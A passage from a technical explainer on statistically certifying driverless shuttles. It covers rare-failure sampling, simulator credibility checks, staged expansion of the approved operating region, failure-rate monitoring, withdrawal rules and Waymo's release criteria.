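| All from ordinary service | 1,000,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 500,000 |
| All with someone stepping out | 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 | Impossible |
| Half and half | 19,700 | 2 in 10,000 | 505,000 |

If testers use only trips on which someone steps out, they will miss half of the failures however many trips they run, yet their results will look precise. Including some ordinary trips protects against this. Statisticians call the combination a *defensive mixture*. With the half-and-half plan, 19,700 trips include about 98 with glare, of which one fails on average. That failure has a weight of two, because the testers drew ordinary trips at half the usual rate, so it doubles the estimate to two in 10,000.

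The protection is limited, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 98 glare trips ends in a failure, and the estimate would then stay near one in 10,000. If a glare failure does occur, the estimate will jump and testers will know they have missed something. They can add glare to the targeted half of the budget and start again. About 19,500 fresh trips will then give a 10% error.

### Turning the estimate into an upper limit

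DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes the process in three stages in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026): find the region where failures are likely, target it, and certify an upper limit on the failure rate. The method comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), by Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues. They take a set of conditions that a simplified model classes as safe and test it in a more realistic simulator.

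To find the failures, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome in untested conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. They run most new tests where the predicted outcome is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, or very uncertain, and the rest at random. They then draw a simple shape around the region where the model predicts failures. A fraction α of the measurement tests comes from inside this shape, and the rest comes from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which lets them calculate an upper limit with confidence 1 − β:

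upper limit = Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

Z is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. The last term accounts for the possibility that the tests missed a rare failure with a large weight.

That allowance greatly increases the number of trips needed at the town's pass mark. For the shuttle whose only failures involve people stepping out, 19,700 half-and-half trips give an estimate of about one in 10,000, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about ten in 10,000. The last term accounts for 8.7 of the ten, and it stays above one in 10,000 until testers have run about 172,000 trips. The ordinary zero-failure test needs 29,956. A simulator might run 172,000 trips easily, but a plan that gives a good estimate with few tests may still be too short to show that the shuttle meets a strict pass mark.

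Dietrich and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems. In the first, one car had to brake behind another. The safe set was based on a car that could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the car in the tests could brake at only 3. About 0.85% of starting conditions led to a collision, nearly all of them close to the edge of the set. The new upper limit approached the true rate faster than a limit based on ordinary sampling did.

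The second system was a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights. Its true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million tests, the new method gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling. The new bound is tighter, as DNV says, but the gain is small. The shape drawn around the drone's failures missed some of them, and the researchers used only 15% of their tests for targeting. Both systems failed roughly 100 times as often as the town would allow, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for failures as rare as the shuttle's.

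### Splitting

Splitting requires a score for how close each trip came to failure, but testers don't need to know the dangerous region in advance. Suppose one simulated trip in ten reaches a first level of danger, one in ten of those reaches a second, one in ten of those reaches a third, and one in ten of those ends in a serious failure. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000, but testers only have to estimate probabilities of one in ten.

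1. Testers run 3,600 trips and keep the 360 or so that reach the first level.
2. They copy each of these about ten times from the moment it reached that level, and continue every copy with fresh random disturbances.
3. They repeat the process at each later level.
4. They multiply the fractions that reached each level.

Under ideal conditions, this takes 14,400 runs for a 10% error. *Adaptive multilevel splitting* chooses the levels as it goes. In each round, it discards the k lowest-scoring trips out of n and replaces them with new trips that get past the level the discarded ones reached. Each round multiplies the estimate by about (1 − k/n). Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average whatever the value of k, and that replacing one trip at a time is most efficient. With many trips in each round, the number of runs needed is about

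[(ln p)² − ln p] / ε².

For the town's limit, this is about 9,400 runs. For a failure rate of one in a billion, it is about 45,000 runs, compared with 100 billion ordinary draws.

These figures assume that testers can create independent new trips beyond any given level, which Bréhier and colleagues call generally unrealistic. In practice, the copies share a history and tend to turn out alike. The score must also reflect the danger. If it measures only distance, a shuttle passing one metre from a pedestrian at walking pace gets the same score as one passing at 40 km/h. Some failures give no warning. If the camera doesn't detect a person in dark clothing, the score may look normal until the collision, leaving splitting with no early levels to use.

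### Tests in simulated traffic

Importance sampling becomes much harder on a long trip through traffic, because testers have to change many decisions by many road users. A trip's weight is the product of one ratio for each changed decision. If testers change 100 decisions, the weight is almost 14,000 when every ratio is 1.1 and about 0.00003 when every ratio is 0.9, so a few trips can dominate the estimate.

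Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by changing very few of the simulated drivers' decisions (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). In their simulator, the cars around the vehicle under test normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to train such a network because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which in one experiment meant removing 99.3% of all time steps.

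On a simulated two-lane motorway, the method estimated the crash rate to within 30% in about 91,000 tests, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. The vehicle crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while it responded to simulated traffic. They reached the same precision in 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million.

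A high crash count can mislead testers. In one failed attempt, Feng and colleagues trained their network only on traffic that the network itself controlled. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final weighted estimate was too low. They solved this by collecting training data with a separate, fixed policy. Their tests varied traffic and road layout but not weather, so the town couldn't use them to measure the shuttle's failures on wet nights.

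Later work has tried to make importance sampling practical for more complex systems. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) develops a method for long sequences of decisions. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) deals with scenarios with many parameters, where the usual way of describing the dangerous region becomes numerically unstable.

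In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the *Nature* paper, tested whole journeys by running the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe on about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The laps also exposed a fault that left the vehicle stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed it. The system passed six of the 14 types of scenario in a separate test of basic skills, which used preset cases and was modelled on a human driving test.

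These results are useful, but a system that crashes about every 330 miles is fairly easy to measure. About 33,000 ordinary simulated miles would include 100 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate with a 10% error. The method would save much more simulation on a system good enough to be considered for release.

### When the simulator is wrong

All of these methods measure how often a system fails in the simulator. Liu and colleagues checked their simulated town by filling it with simulated human drivers, who had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This is good evidence that the traffic as a whole is realistic, but it doesn't show that the simulated cameras and brakes behave like real ones, or that people would drive the same way around a driverless vehicle. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable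 Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that an image that looks photorealistic to a person isn't necessarily realistic to a neural network.

UN rules for driverless vehicles require evidence that a simulation is credible, and Zhao and colleagues propose one way to check. Let θₛ and θᵣ be the true failure rates in simulation and on the road, and let eₛ and eᵣ be the estimates from tests. The gap between the estimates has three parts:

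eₛ − eᵣ = (eₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − eᵣ).

The first and last parts are sampling errors, which shrink as testers run more trips in simulation and on the road. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which testers can reduce only by improving the simulator.

In their invented example, Zhao and colleagues count near misses as failures and want at least 95% confidence that the road and simulator estimates differ by no more than two percentage points. In the first comparison, the standard errors are 0.81 points for the road and 0.33 for the simulator, which combine to 0.88. The observed gap is 1.15 points, so the calculated probability that the difference is within two points is 83%, below the required 95%.

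| Simulator | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Probability of a gap within 2 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% | Fails |
| Original, more runs | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 102 in 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% | Fails |
| Improved | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 58 in 2,000 (2.9%) | Just over 95% | Passes |

If the original simulator's rate had stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited simulated runs would have raised the probability only to about 85%.

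Zhao and colleagues then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and find 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval covers only the rate in the simulator. The rate on the road is less certain, because the 500 road scenarios alone are consistent with anything from 1.8% to 5.0%, and the check allows a gap of two percentage points, which is more than half the estimated rate. The totals can also be similar when the failures are different, for example if the simulator makes wet nights too easy and dry days too hard. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better check would treat hazards the simulator misses as more serious than false alarms.

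Zhao and colleagues also warn that the check can pass for the wrong reason when failures are very rare. A shuttle exactly at the town's limit has a 95% chance of completing 500 road trips without a serious failure, and one that fails ten times as often still has a 61% chance. If no serious failure occurs, even a simulator in which the shuttle can never fail would match the road results perfectly. To trust the simulator, they would also want evidence about the quality of its physical models and how engineers developed it. They leave how to combine that evidence with test results to future work.

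Comparing overall failure rates can't save the town much road testing. If the shuttle's true rate is one in 10,000, estimating it on the road to within half a failure per 10,000 trips, at 95% confidence, takes about 154,000 trips, five times as many as the zero-failure test the town hoped to avoid.

The town can do better by concentrating its physical tests on the situations where the simulated failures occur. If people stepping out cause all the serious failures, about 1,500 track tests with a moving dummy would measure the failure rate in that situation to within half a percentage point. Since the situation arises on only 1% of trips, the overall rate would be measured to within the same half a failure per 10,000 trips. But this estimate is accurate only if the track tests resemble the street and the 1% share is right. If people step out on 2% of trips, the shuttle has twice as many of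 these failures as the town calculated. The track tests also can't detect failures in other situations, such as glare, so the town still needs ordinary trips on its own streets.

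## Enlarging the verified region and withdrawing approval

Suppose the second shuttle model has passed a gate for dry days, where it has 0.4 serious failures per 10,000 trips. The town now has to decide whether to let it run on wet days too. It can treat each decision of this kind as one turn of a cycle:

1. Approve the shuttle for a small region, such as dry days.
2. Run few trips at first, so that an undetected fault does little harm.
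3. Gather evidence about the next cell, such as wet days, in simulation, on a test track and with an operator on board.
4. Run the gate for that cell.
5. Extend the approval if the shuttle passes, hold it where it is if the evidence falls short, or retreat to a smaller region if the service turns out worse than expected.

Test pilots have long expanded an aircraft's flight envelope this way, one test point at a time. The envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads at which the aircraft may fly. NASA wants its experimental X-59 to reach Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, but Flying Magazine's *NASA's Supersonic X-59 Pushes the Envelope* (2026) describes months of gentler manoeuvres over the Mojave Desert before that. Tech Briefs describes a NASA method that calculates at each test point how much margin remains before flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing, and updates the envelope accordingly.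 Flight data also improve the simulators that engineers use to plan the next expansion, according to a NASA abstract in *Sample records for flight envelope estimation*. In the Stanford interview, Kochenderfer likewise recommends using experience from a limited deployment of driverless cars to correct the simulation.

Even with these precautions, Hashii and Thompson's *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer* calls envelope expansion high-risk work. Driving is harder in one respect, because a system can fail without warning. In flight tests, the flutter margin shrinks as the aircraft approaches danger, so engineers can see the risk before they take the next step. A shuttle's camera can work well on a hundred wet streets and then miss a pedestrian on the next.

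### How quickly to add trips

Each month of safe service gives the town some reason to allow more trips. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how many more, using conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor states only a prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults. To be 95% confident of no accident over a further period, the assessor needs these prior probabilities:

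| Further operation, as a multiple of accident-free operation so far | Prior probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

If the town had good grounds for a prior of 92%, 1,000 dry-day trips without a serious failure would justify 5,000 more. Those would last 250 days at 20 trips a day, but only 42 days at 120 a day. A fleet that grows at a constant rate will make five times as many trips as it has so far in only about 1.45 times the time it has been running. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a manufacturer quadruples production after five years, and the period it can be confident about falls from 7.2 years to 4.5, then takes about three more years to recover.

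Bishop and colleagues consider the method best suited to simple vehicles on closed sites, such as mines. Such a high prior is hard to justify for a complex learned system, but confidence in a very low failure rate has almost the same effect over a short early period. A single accident also destroys all the confidence gained through the method. A shuttle exactly at the town's limit has about a 10% chance of a serious failure in its first 1,000 trips and a 50% chance in its first 7,000. The town could therefore use this calculation only in the opening weeks.

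### What dry days reveal about wet days

The strictest position is that dry-day trips are no evidence of safety on wet days. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Under that rule, the town would need 29,956 wet-day trips without a serious failure, however well the shuttle had done on dry days. On average, about 30 of its 200 daily trips are wet-day trips, so this would take 2.7 years. Testing afresh assumes only that the new trips are independent and representative of wet days. That assumption fails if, for example, most of them come from one drizzly autumn. Salako and colleagues think the standard's rule wastes useful evidence, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

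**"No worse than" arguments.** An assessor may have good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) expresses this belief as a probability. In its example, a car has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer, in the same city with the same software. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is no higher in summer. The assessor also has 80% prior confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.

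The aim is to show that the system fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. Each further winter scenario adds less, because the assessor still doubts whether the system is at least as reliable in summer as in winter.

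That doubt is the weak point, because conditions that seem easier can be worse. Summer might have fewer difficult scenarios but more low sun, and if glare causes most of the car's failures, summer is worse. The method can also give odd results. Salako and colleagues calculated how much new testing a system would need to support a limit of one failure in 100 million uses. With a very short record from the old conditions, the system needed more new testing than if the assessor had ignored that record. With more than about ten billion failure-free uses in the old conditions, the new testing required became enormous. This happened because the stated beliefs allowed that a system could be almost perfect in the old conditions and just miss the limit in the new ones, and a very long failure-free record gives that possibility more weight. Salako and colleagues advise assessors who get such a result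 to look for knowledge they forgot to state. They also warn against choosing the form of the belief that gives the most favourable answer.

The argument doesn't support extending the shuttle's approval from dry roads to wet ones, because nobody has good reason to believe that wet roads are no worse. A long record on wet days could support approval for dry days, but careful expansion starts with the easiest conditions, so most extensions go from easier to harder. The argument is more useful for deliberately harsh tests. If testers include more heavy rain than the town gets and keep everything else realistic, a pass supports the claim that the shuttle is safe enough in the town's milder weather.

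Engineers may instead assume smoothness, meaning that similar conditions give similar results. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this assumption in SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for a system's best setting without trying any that score below a safety threshold h.

1. Engineers supply a few conditions they already know to be safe.
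2. A Gaussian process predicts the score in every other condition, with a lower and an upper limit.
3. Engineers also state the fastest rate L at which the score can change between neighbouring conditions. If a safe condition x has a lower limit ℓ(x), then another condition x′ at distance d(x, x′) also counts as safe when ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
4. The algorithm tests the most uncertain condition among those that could enlarge the safe set or could turn out to be the best.
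5. It updates its predictions and repeats.

Suppose the shuttle brakes for an obstacle on a test track, and the score is the distance left between them when it stops. The engineers want at least 2 metres, and assume that each extra millimetre of water reduces this distance by at most 1 metre.

| Water depth tested | Lower limit on distance left | Greatest depth now considered safe |
|---|---|---|
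| 0 mm | 8 m | 6 mm |
| 6 mm | 7 m | 11 mm |
| 11 mm | 5 m | 14 mm |
| 14 mm | 3 m | 15 mm |

The steps get smaller as the safety margin shrinks. But if the tyres start to lose contact with the road at 6 millimetres of water, and each further millimetre adds 2 metres to the stopping distance, the next test at 11 millimetres ends 3 metres past the obstacle. The algorithm also can't reach safe conditions beyond a dangerous range, because it only extends outwards from conditions already found to be safe.

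Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every test stays above the threshold. The proof needs limits on how fast the score can change and on the function's norm, a measure of its complexity. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot currently work out the norm reliably from what they usually know about a system. As far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the proven error limits with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, and so lost the guarantee. In their simulations, a wrong value for the norm led to significant safety violations.

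For safety, their alternative relies only on the maximum rate of change and a limit on measurement noise, which engineers can sometimes derive from physics. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the maximum rate of change is about as hard to estimate as the norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have nevertheless used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors and walking robots. Braking distance probably changes smoothly with water depth up to a point, but a neural network's ability to recognise a pedestrian may not.

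SafeOpt also keeps a score above a threshold, whereas the gate limits how often failures occur. For wet days, the town could use SafeOpt to choose which depths to test next on the track, but the town would still need a new gate before carrying passengers in the rain.

### A separate limit for each cell

The town might be tempted to run one gate for all days together. Wet days would make up 20% of the enlarged region, since they account for 15 of every 75 daytime trips. With 0.4 serious failures per 10,000 trips on dry days and 3.4 on wet days, the average is

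0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 1.0,

which is just within the limit. People who travel in the rain would face more than three times the permitted risk, and the good dry-day record would hide it.

Reusing the old dry-day trips makes this worse. If the shuttle has already completed 29,956 of them without a serious failure, the town needs only 7,489 wet-day trips to get the right mix. If those also produce no serious failures, the combined record exceeds what the gate requires, but the wet-day trips alone rule out only rates above 4 per 10,000. The second shuttle's true wet-day rate is 2 per 10,000, twice the limit. It would complete those 7,489 trips without a serious failure 22% of the time, but would pass a full wet-day gate only 0.2% of the time.

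Separate gates give an unsafe shuttle more chances to pass one of them by luck. If its failure rate is exactly at the limit in all four conditions, and each gate has 95% confidence, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The chance is lower if only some conditions are that bad. The town can keep the total at 5% in several ways:

- It can divide the 5% equally, so that each gate allows a 1.25% chance of a false pass. Each zero-failure test then takes about 43,800 trips instead of 29,956.
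- It can fix the order of the gates in advance and stop for good at the first one the shuttle fails. Each gate can then keep its full 5%, because no false approval can happen unless the first unacceptable condition in the order passes.
- If it doesn't know how many cells it will eventually add, it can start at 2.5% and halve the allowance at each new gate, as for repeated attempts.

Stopping for good after a failed gate requires few trips, but a good shuttle would probably get stuck early, because even one with half the permitted failure rate passes a zero-failure gate only 22% of the time. Dividing the 5% is more practical for a town that wants to continue with dry nights after failing the gate for wet days. Any second attempt at a gate must use part of the same 5%.

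### Testing with a person on board

The shuttle needs evidence from wet days before it can be approved to carry passengers on its own in those conditions. In *shadow running*, a person drives while the software records what it would have done. This can reveal pedestrians the software failed to notice, but it can't show what would have happened if the software had been driving, because after their first disagreement the shuttle still follows the person's decisions.

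In a supervised stage, the software drives, and the results measure the shuttle and its operator together. If the operator prevents nine out of ten serious failures, a shuttle that would have ten serious failures per 10,000 trips on its own has only one, and appears to meet the town's limit.

To estimate the shuttle's own failure rate, the town has to work out what would have happened without each intervention. Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss the same difficulty in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, for a software monitor that can stop a car's planned manoeuvre. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it from data recorded beforehand. The reconstruction depends on a model of how everyone would have moved. If an operator intervenes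 12 times in 30,000 wet-day trips and nobody crashes, the shuttle's observed rate is between zero and four serious failures per 10,000 trips, depending on how many interventions were needed.

The log therefore has to record the software version, the conditions and the sensor data before each intervention. It should also distinguish needless stops from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that omits the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

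The same problem arises for AI agents whose uncertain cases go to human reviewers. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates a 95% lower limit on the reliability of the combined process. The limit accounts for statistical uncertainty in the cases the agent handled alone, but uses an assumed figure for the reviewers' reliability. One setup let the agent handle 89% of cases. Its estimated reliability was just above the required 76%, but the lower limit was 3.7 points below the estimate, so the setup failed. Its margin of error was the widest of the setups compared because it relied least on the assumed figure. Sending more cases to reviewers would have narrowed the margin, even though nobody had measured how well the reviewers perform.

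Removing the operator also counts as extending the verified region. Passengers may behave differently, and no operator is on board to help when the shuttle stops in an awkward place. The town should start again with few trips, even in conditions where the supervised shuttle did well.

### When a software update voids the evidence

Restarting all tests after every update is the safest rule, but it can be impractical. At 120 dry-day trips a day, the dry-day gate alone takes about 250 days, so a developer who retrains the shuttle every three months would never finish it.

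Some updates justify keeping part of the evidence. A new ticket screen shouldn't matter if engineers can show it isn't connected to the driving software. An independent emergency brake is a harder case. Salako and colleagues argue that adding such protection usually leaves a system no worse, because the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed. But a brake that reacts to a harmless shadow could cause a rear-end collision. Fixing a known fault usually helps too, but some fixes introduce new faults.

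Retraining a neural network gives the weakest grounds for relying on earlier records. Bishop and colleagues warn that with machine learning, attempts to remove faults might make the failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement. The town should require a retrained shuttle to pass new gates, and let the old version keep running until the new one passes. Earlier records can still help engineers choose which scenarios to check first.

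### Watching for change

Once the service is running, the shuttle or its remote operator must detect when a trip leaves the approved region. Slower changes appear only in the records of many trips. The mix of conditions may shift, or the shuttle may start to fail more often in the same conditions, for example because its sensors have aged.

The town can respond to a shift in the mix before any failures appear. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* modelled a rollout from one city to another and found that the estimated risk eventually exceeded its limit when tests were added at a steady pace, but stayed below it when tests were added whenever the risk was about to exceed the limit. The second approach needed hardly any tests while the service stayed in one city and most of them during the move.

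Many shifts are harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a good alarm ignores these, and that frequent checking shouldn't produce more false alarms. Ordinary tests produce more false alarms the more often they are run. A town that ran a fresh test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

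*Anytime-valid* tests solve this problem, and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) explains them as a form of betting. For the shuttle, the monitor could track an imaginary stake that starts at 1 and is bet on a rate of four serious failures per 10,000 trips rather than one. Each serious failure multiplies the stake by 4, and each other trip multiplies it by 0.9996/0.9999. Each multiplier is the outcome's probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. As long as the shuttle is within the limit, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The town can therefore check the stake after every trip and suspend the service if it reaches 20.

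The alarm would sound after three serious failures in about the first 3,900 trips, four in 8,500 or five in 13,100. If the rate were four per 10,000 from the start, the alarm would take about 14,000 trips on average, or ten weeks, and the shuttle would have had five or six serious failures by then. If the rate were two per 10,000, the alarm might never sound. The town could catch smaller increases by splitting the stake among several bets. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) considers the average time to a correct alarm as well as the chance of a false one.

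A long good record also makes this monitor slower to raise an alarm. After 10,000 trips without a serious failure, the stake has fallen to 0.05, and it takes five failures in quick succession to trigger the alarm instead of three. Restarting the monitor on fixed dates helps, but the town has to split the 5% among the restarts.

Failures can also take time to confirm. Reviewers might need weeks to decide whether a near-collision could have injured someone. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) looks at monitoring substitute signals when confirmation is slow. For example, the town could count sudden braking, but it would have to keep checking that sudden braking still predicts serious failures.

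The gate requires evidence that the shuttle is safe enough before it can run. The monitor reverses this burden of proof, because an approved shuttle keeps running until the evidence shows that it isn't safe enough. The town could restore the original burden by letting the approval expire each year. At 200 trips a day, a year's record with no more than two serious failures would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. A shuttle that has serious failures at a fifth of the permitted rate would qualify for renewal about 82% of the time.

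### Rules for retreat

After an accident, an operator has reasons to keep the service running and a town may be under pressure to shut it down. Both can avoid an argument by agreeing on the responses beforehand:

| Trigger | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Water on the route is deeper than 2 cm, or forecasters expect it to be | Close the affected streets, or stop the service until the water has gone | Operator |
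| A serious failure in the first 1,000 trips in a new condition | Return to the previous region and investigate | Operator, then town |
| The monitor's stake reaches 20 | Suspend the service and require a new gate | Town |
| Wet trips become twice as common as in the tests | Hold all extensions and recalculate the overall failure rate | Town |
| The developer retrains the driving software | Keep the old version in service and test the new one under supervision | Developer and town |

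A shuttle with half the permitted failure rate still has a 5% chance of triggering the rule for the first 1,000 trips. That seems acceptable, because the town knows least about a condition when the shuttle has just started driving in it.

California regulators barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 17 November 2026 after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The ban removed one part of the approved region and left the rest. The next day, Waymo itself suspended its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and flooding, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet first, but one car still blocked a flooded junction, and floodwater or some other fault disabled another, according to The Machine Record's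 *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

Waymo paused service before the next storm. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the pause began on 23 November because of the forecast. The night before, San Francisco's mayor had announced that the company agreed to it (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). Waymo was approved to operate in all rain, so its permit alone would not have kept the cars off the road.

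Stopping on a forecast avoids stranding cars in floodwater, but it also cancels trips on days when the storm misses. The town could let the operator, the regulator or the mayor's office suspend the shuttle without waiting for the others. Restarting should be harder than suspending. The operator can resume service after a flood once the streets are back within the written limits, but the shuttle should have to pass a new gate after an alarm about the failure rate.

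## Release decisions for driverless vehicles

Driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, so companies and regulators have had to decide when a system is ready. Waymo has published the criteria it uses, California rewrote its permit rules in April 2026, and a UN forum adopted the first global regulations two months later. All three call for test results, but none makes a published failure rate the condition for release.

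### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, approves a particular combination of software, hardware and vehicle for a particular service. The company applies the same analysis before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and the introduction of new vehicles, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*. Its twelve criteria use different kinds of evidence:

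| Evidence | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Rates and scores | Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each level of severity, against a human benchmark |
| Rates and scores | Collision avoidance testing | Results in conflicts that other road users start, against a model of an attentive driver |
| Rates and scores | Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, against targets |
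| Rates and scores | Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios and rates of violations, against targets |
| Mixed | Vulnerable road users | Results involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, drawn from all the criteria |
| Mixed | High-severity assessment | Coverage of scenarios likely to cause serious injury, how often new ones turn up, and results in them |
| Process | System safety | Whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and the fixes these call for |
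| Process | Cybersecurity | How the company handles weaknesses, given the difficulty of an attack and the harm it could do |
| Process | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each written requirement |
| Process | Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have judged each bug by its worst plausible outcome and resolved it |
| Process | Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed every remaining risk above "very low" and met their deadlines |
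| Process | Field safety | Whether staff monitor cars in service and act on new hazards |

The process criteria mainly show whether Waymo did the work it planned. They don't give a failure rate, but they can reveal dangers that test driving would miss, such as a way for an attacker to reach the cars' software.

Predicted collision risk is the criterion most like a statistical gate. Waymo combines collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service, simulates other ways they could have turned out, and calculates a crash rate for the new release. Reviewers compare this rate with the rate for human drivers and consider how confident they can be in the difference. They also check whether the new release does worse than earlier ones. Using data from earlier releases whose behaviour Waymo considers still relevant greatly reduces the driving needed, but the prediction then relies on both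 the simulation and the judgement that the update changed little.

Collision avoidance testing compares Waymo's system, in selected conflicts, with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. A scenario counts in the system's favour if the system does better than the model, and against it if the system does worse. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. This score is not a failure rate. Suppose the system does better than the model in 30 of 100 scenarios, equally well in 60 and worse in 10. If all scenarios count equally, the system is 20 scenarios ahead. But if the 10 where it does worse represent half of all such conflicts on the road, it could still be more dangerous than an attentive driver.

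Waymo can set traffic-rule targets per mile or per encounter, and the choice matters when a situation is rare. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and wrongly drives past one in 20. It breaks the rule only once every 200,000 miles, which is a low rate per mile, but it fails in 5% of the encounters, when children may be crossing.

### Who approves a release

Three groups within Waymo take part in each decision:

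1. Methodology owners, who are each responsible for a criterion, propose targets, oversee the evaluation and report on the release.
2. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the targets and reports, and recommends whether to approve.
3. A safety board approves the targets, makes the final decision and is accountable for the whole process.

Waymo sets or reconfirms every target before the evaluation begins, as a statistical release gate requires. A separate team writes the safety case, in which it examines whether the review process is sound, and another internal reviewer checks the team's work for bias.

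Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, so nobody outside Waymo can check a decision against them. They want industry and regulators to agree first on which measures to use, then on minimum benchmarks. They also say that combining the risks from so many sources into a single number is not currently achievable, so Waymo weighs the results by judgement, and no criterion has formal priority. One failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although Waymo has blocked a release or restricted a running service because of a single event.

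There is a good case for using judgement here, because a low predicted crash rate does not measure whether an attacker could disable the fleet, and any formula for trading one risk against the other would be largely arbitrary. But if good results can outweigh any weak one, no particular result is certain to stop a release. The company that wants to sell rides is also deciding how much risk the public will bear. Waymo could keep its overall judgement but set a maximum predicted injury rate, at a stated confidence, that no other result could outweigh. If it published that limit, cities could compare it with the actual injury rate after release.

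The safety board can also limit the risk of a release it approves, in four ways:

- It chooses which ODD attributes to include, and can leave out a newer capability such as driving in denser fog.
- It phases the rollout across the fleet and in each city, following a plan written beforehand, with extra monitoring at the start.
- It caps the number of miles the fleet may drive.
- It allocates those miles between cities, since the same software may meet much more rain in one city than in another.

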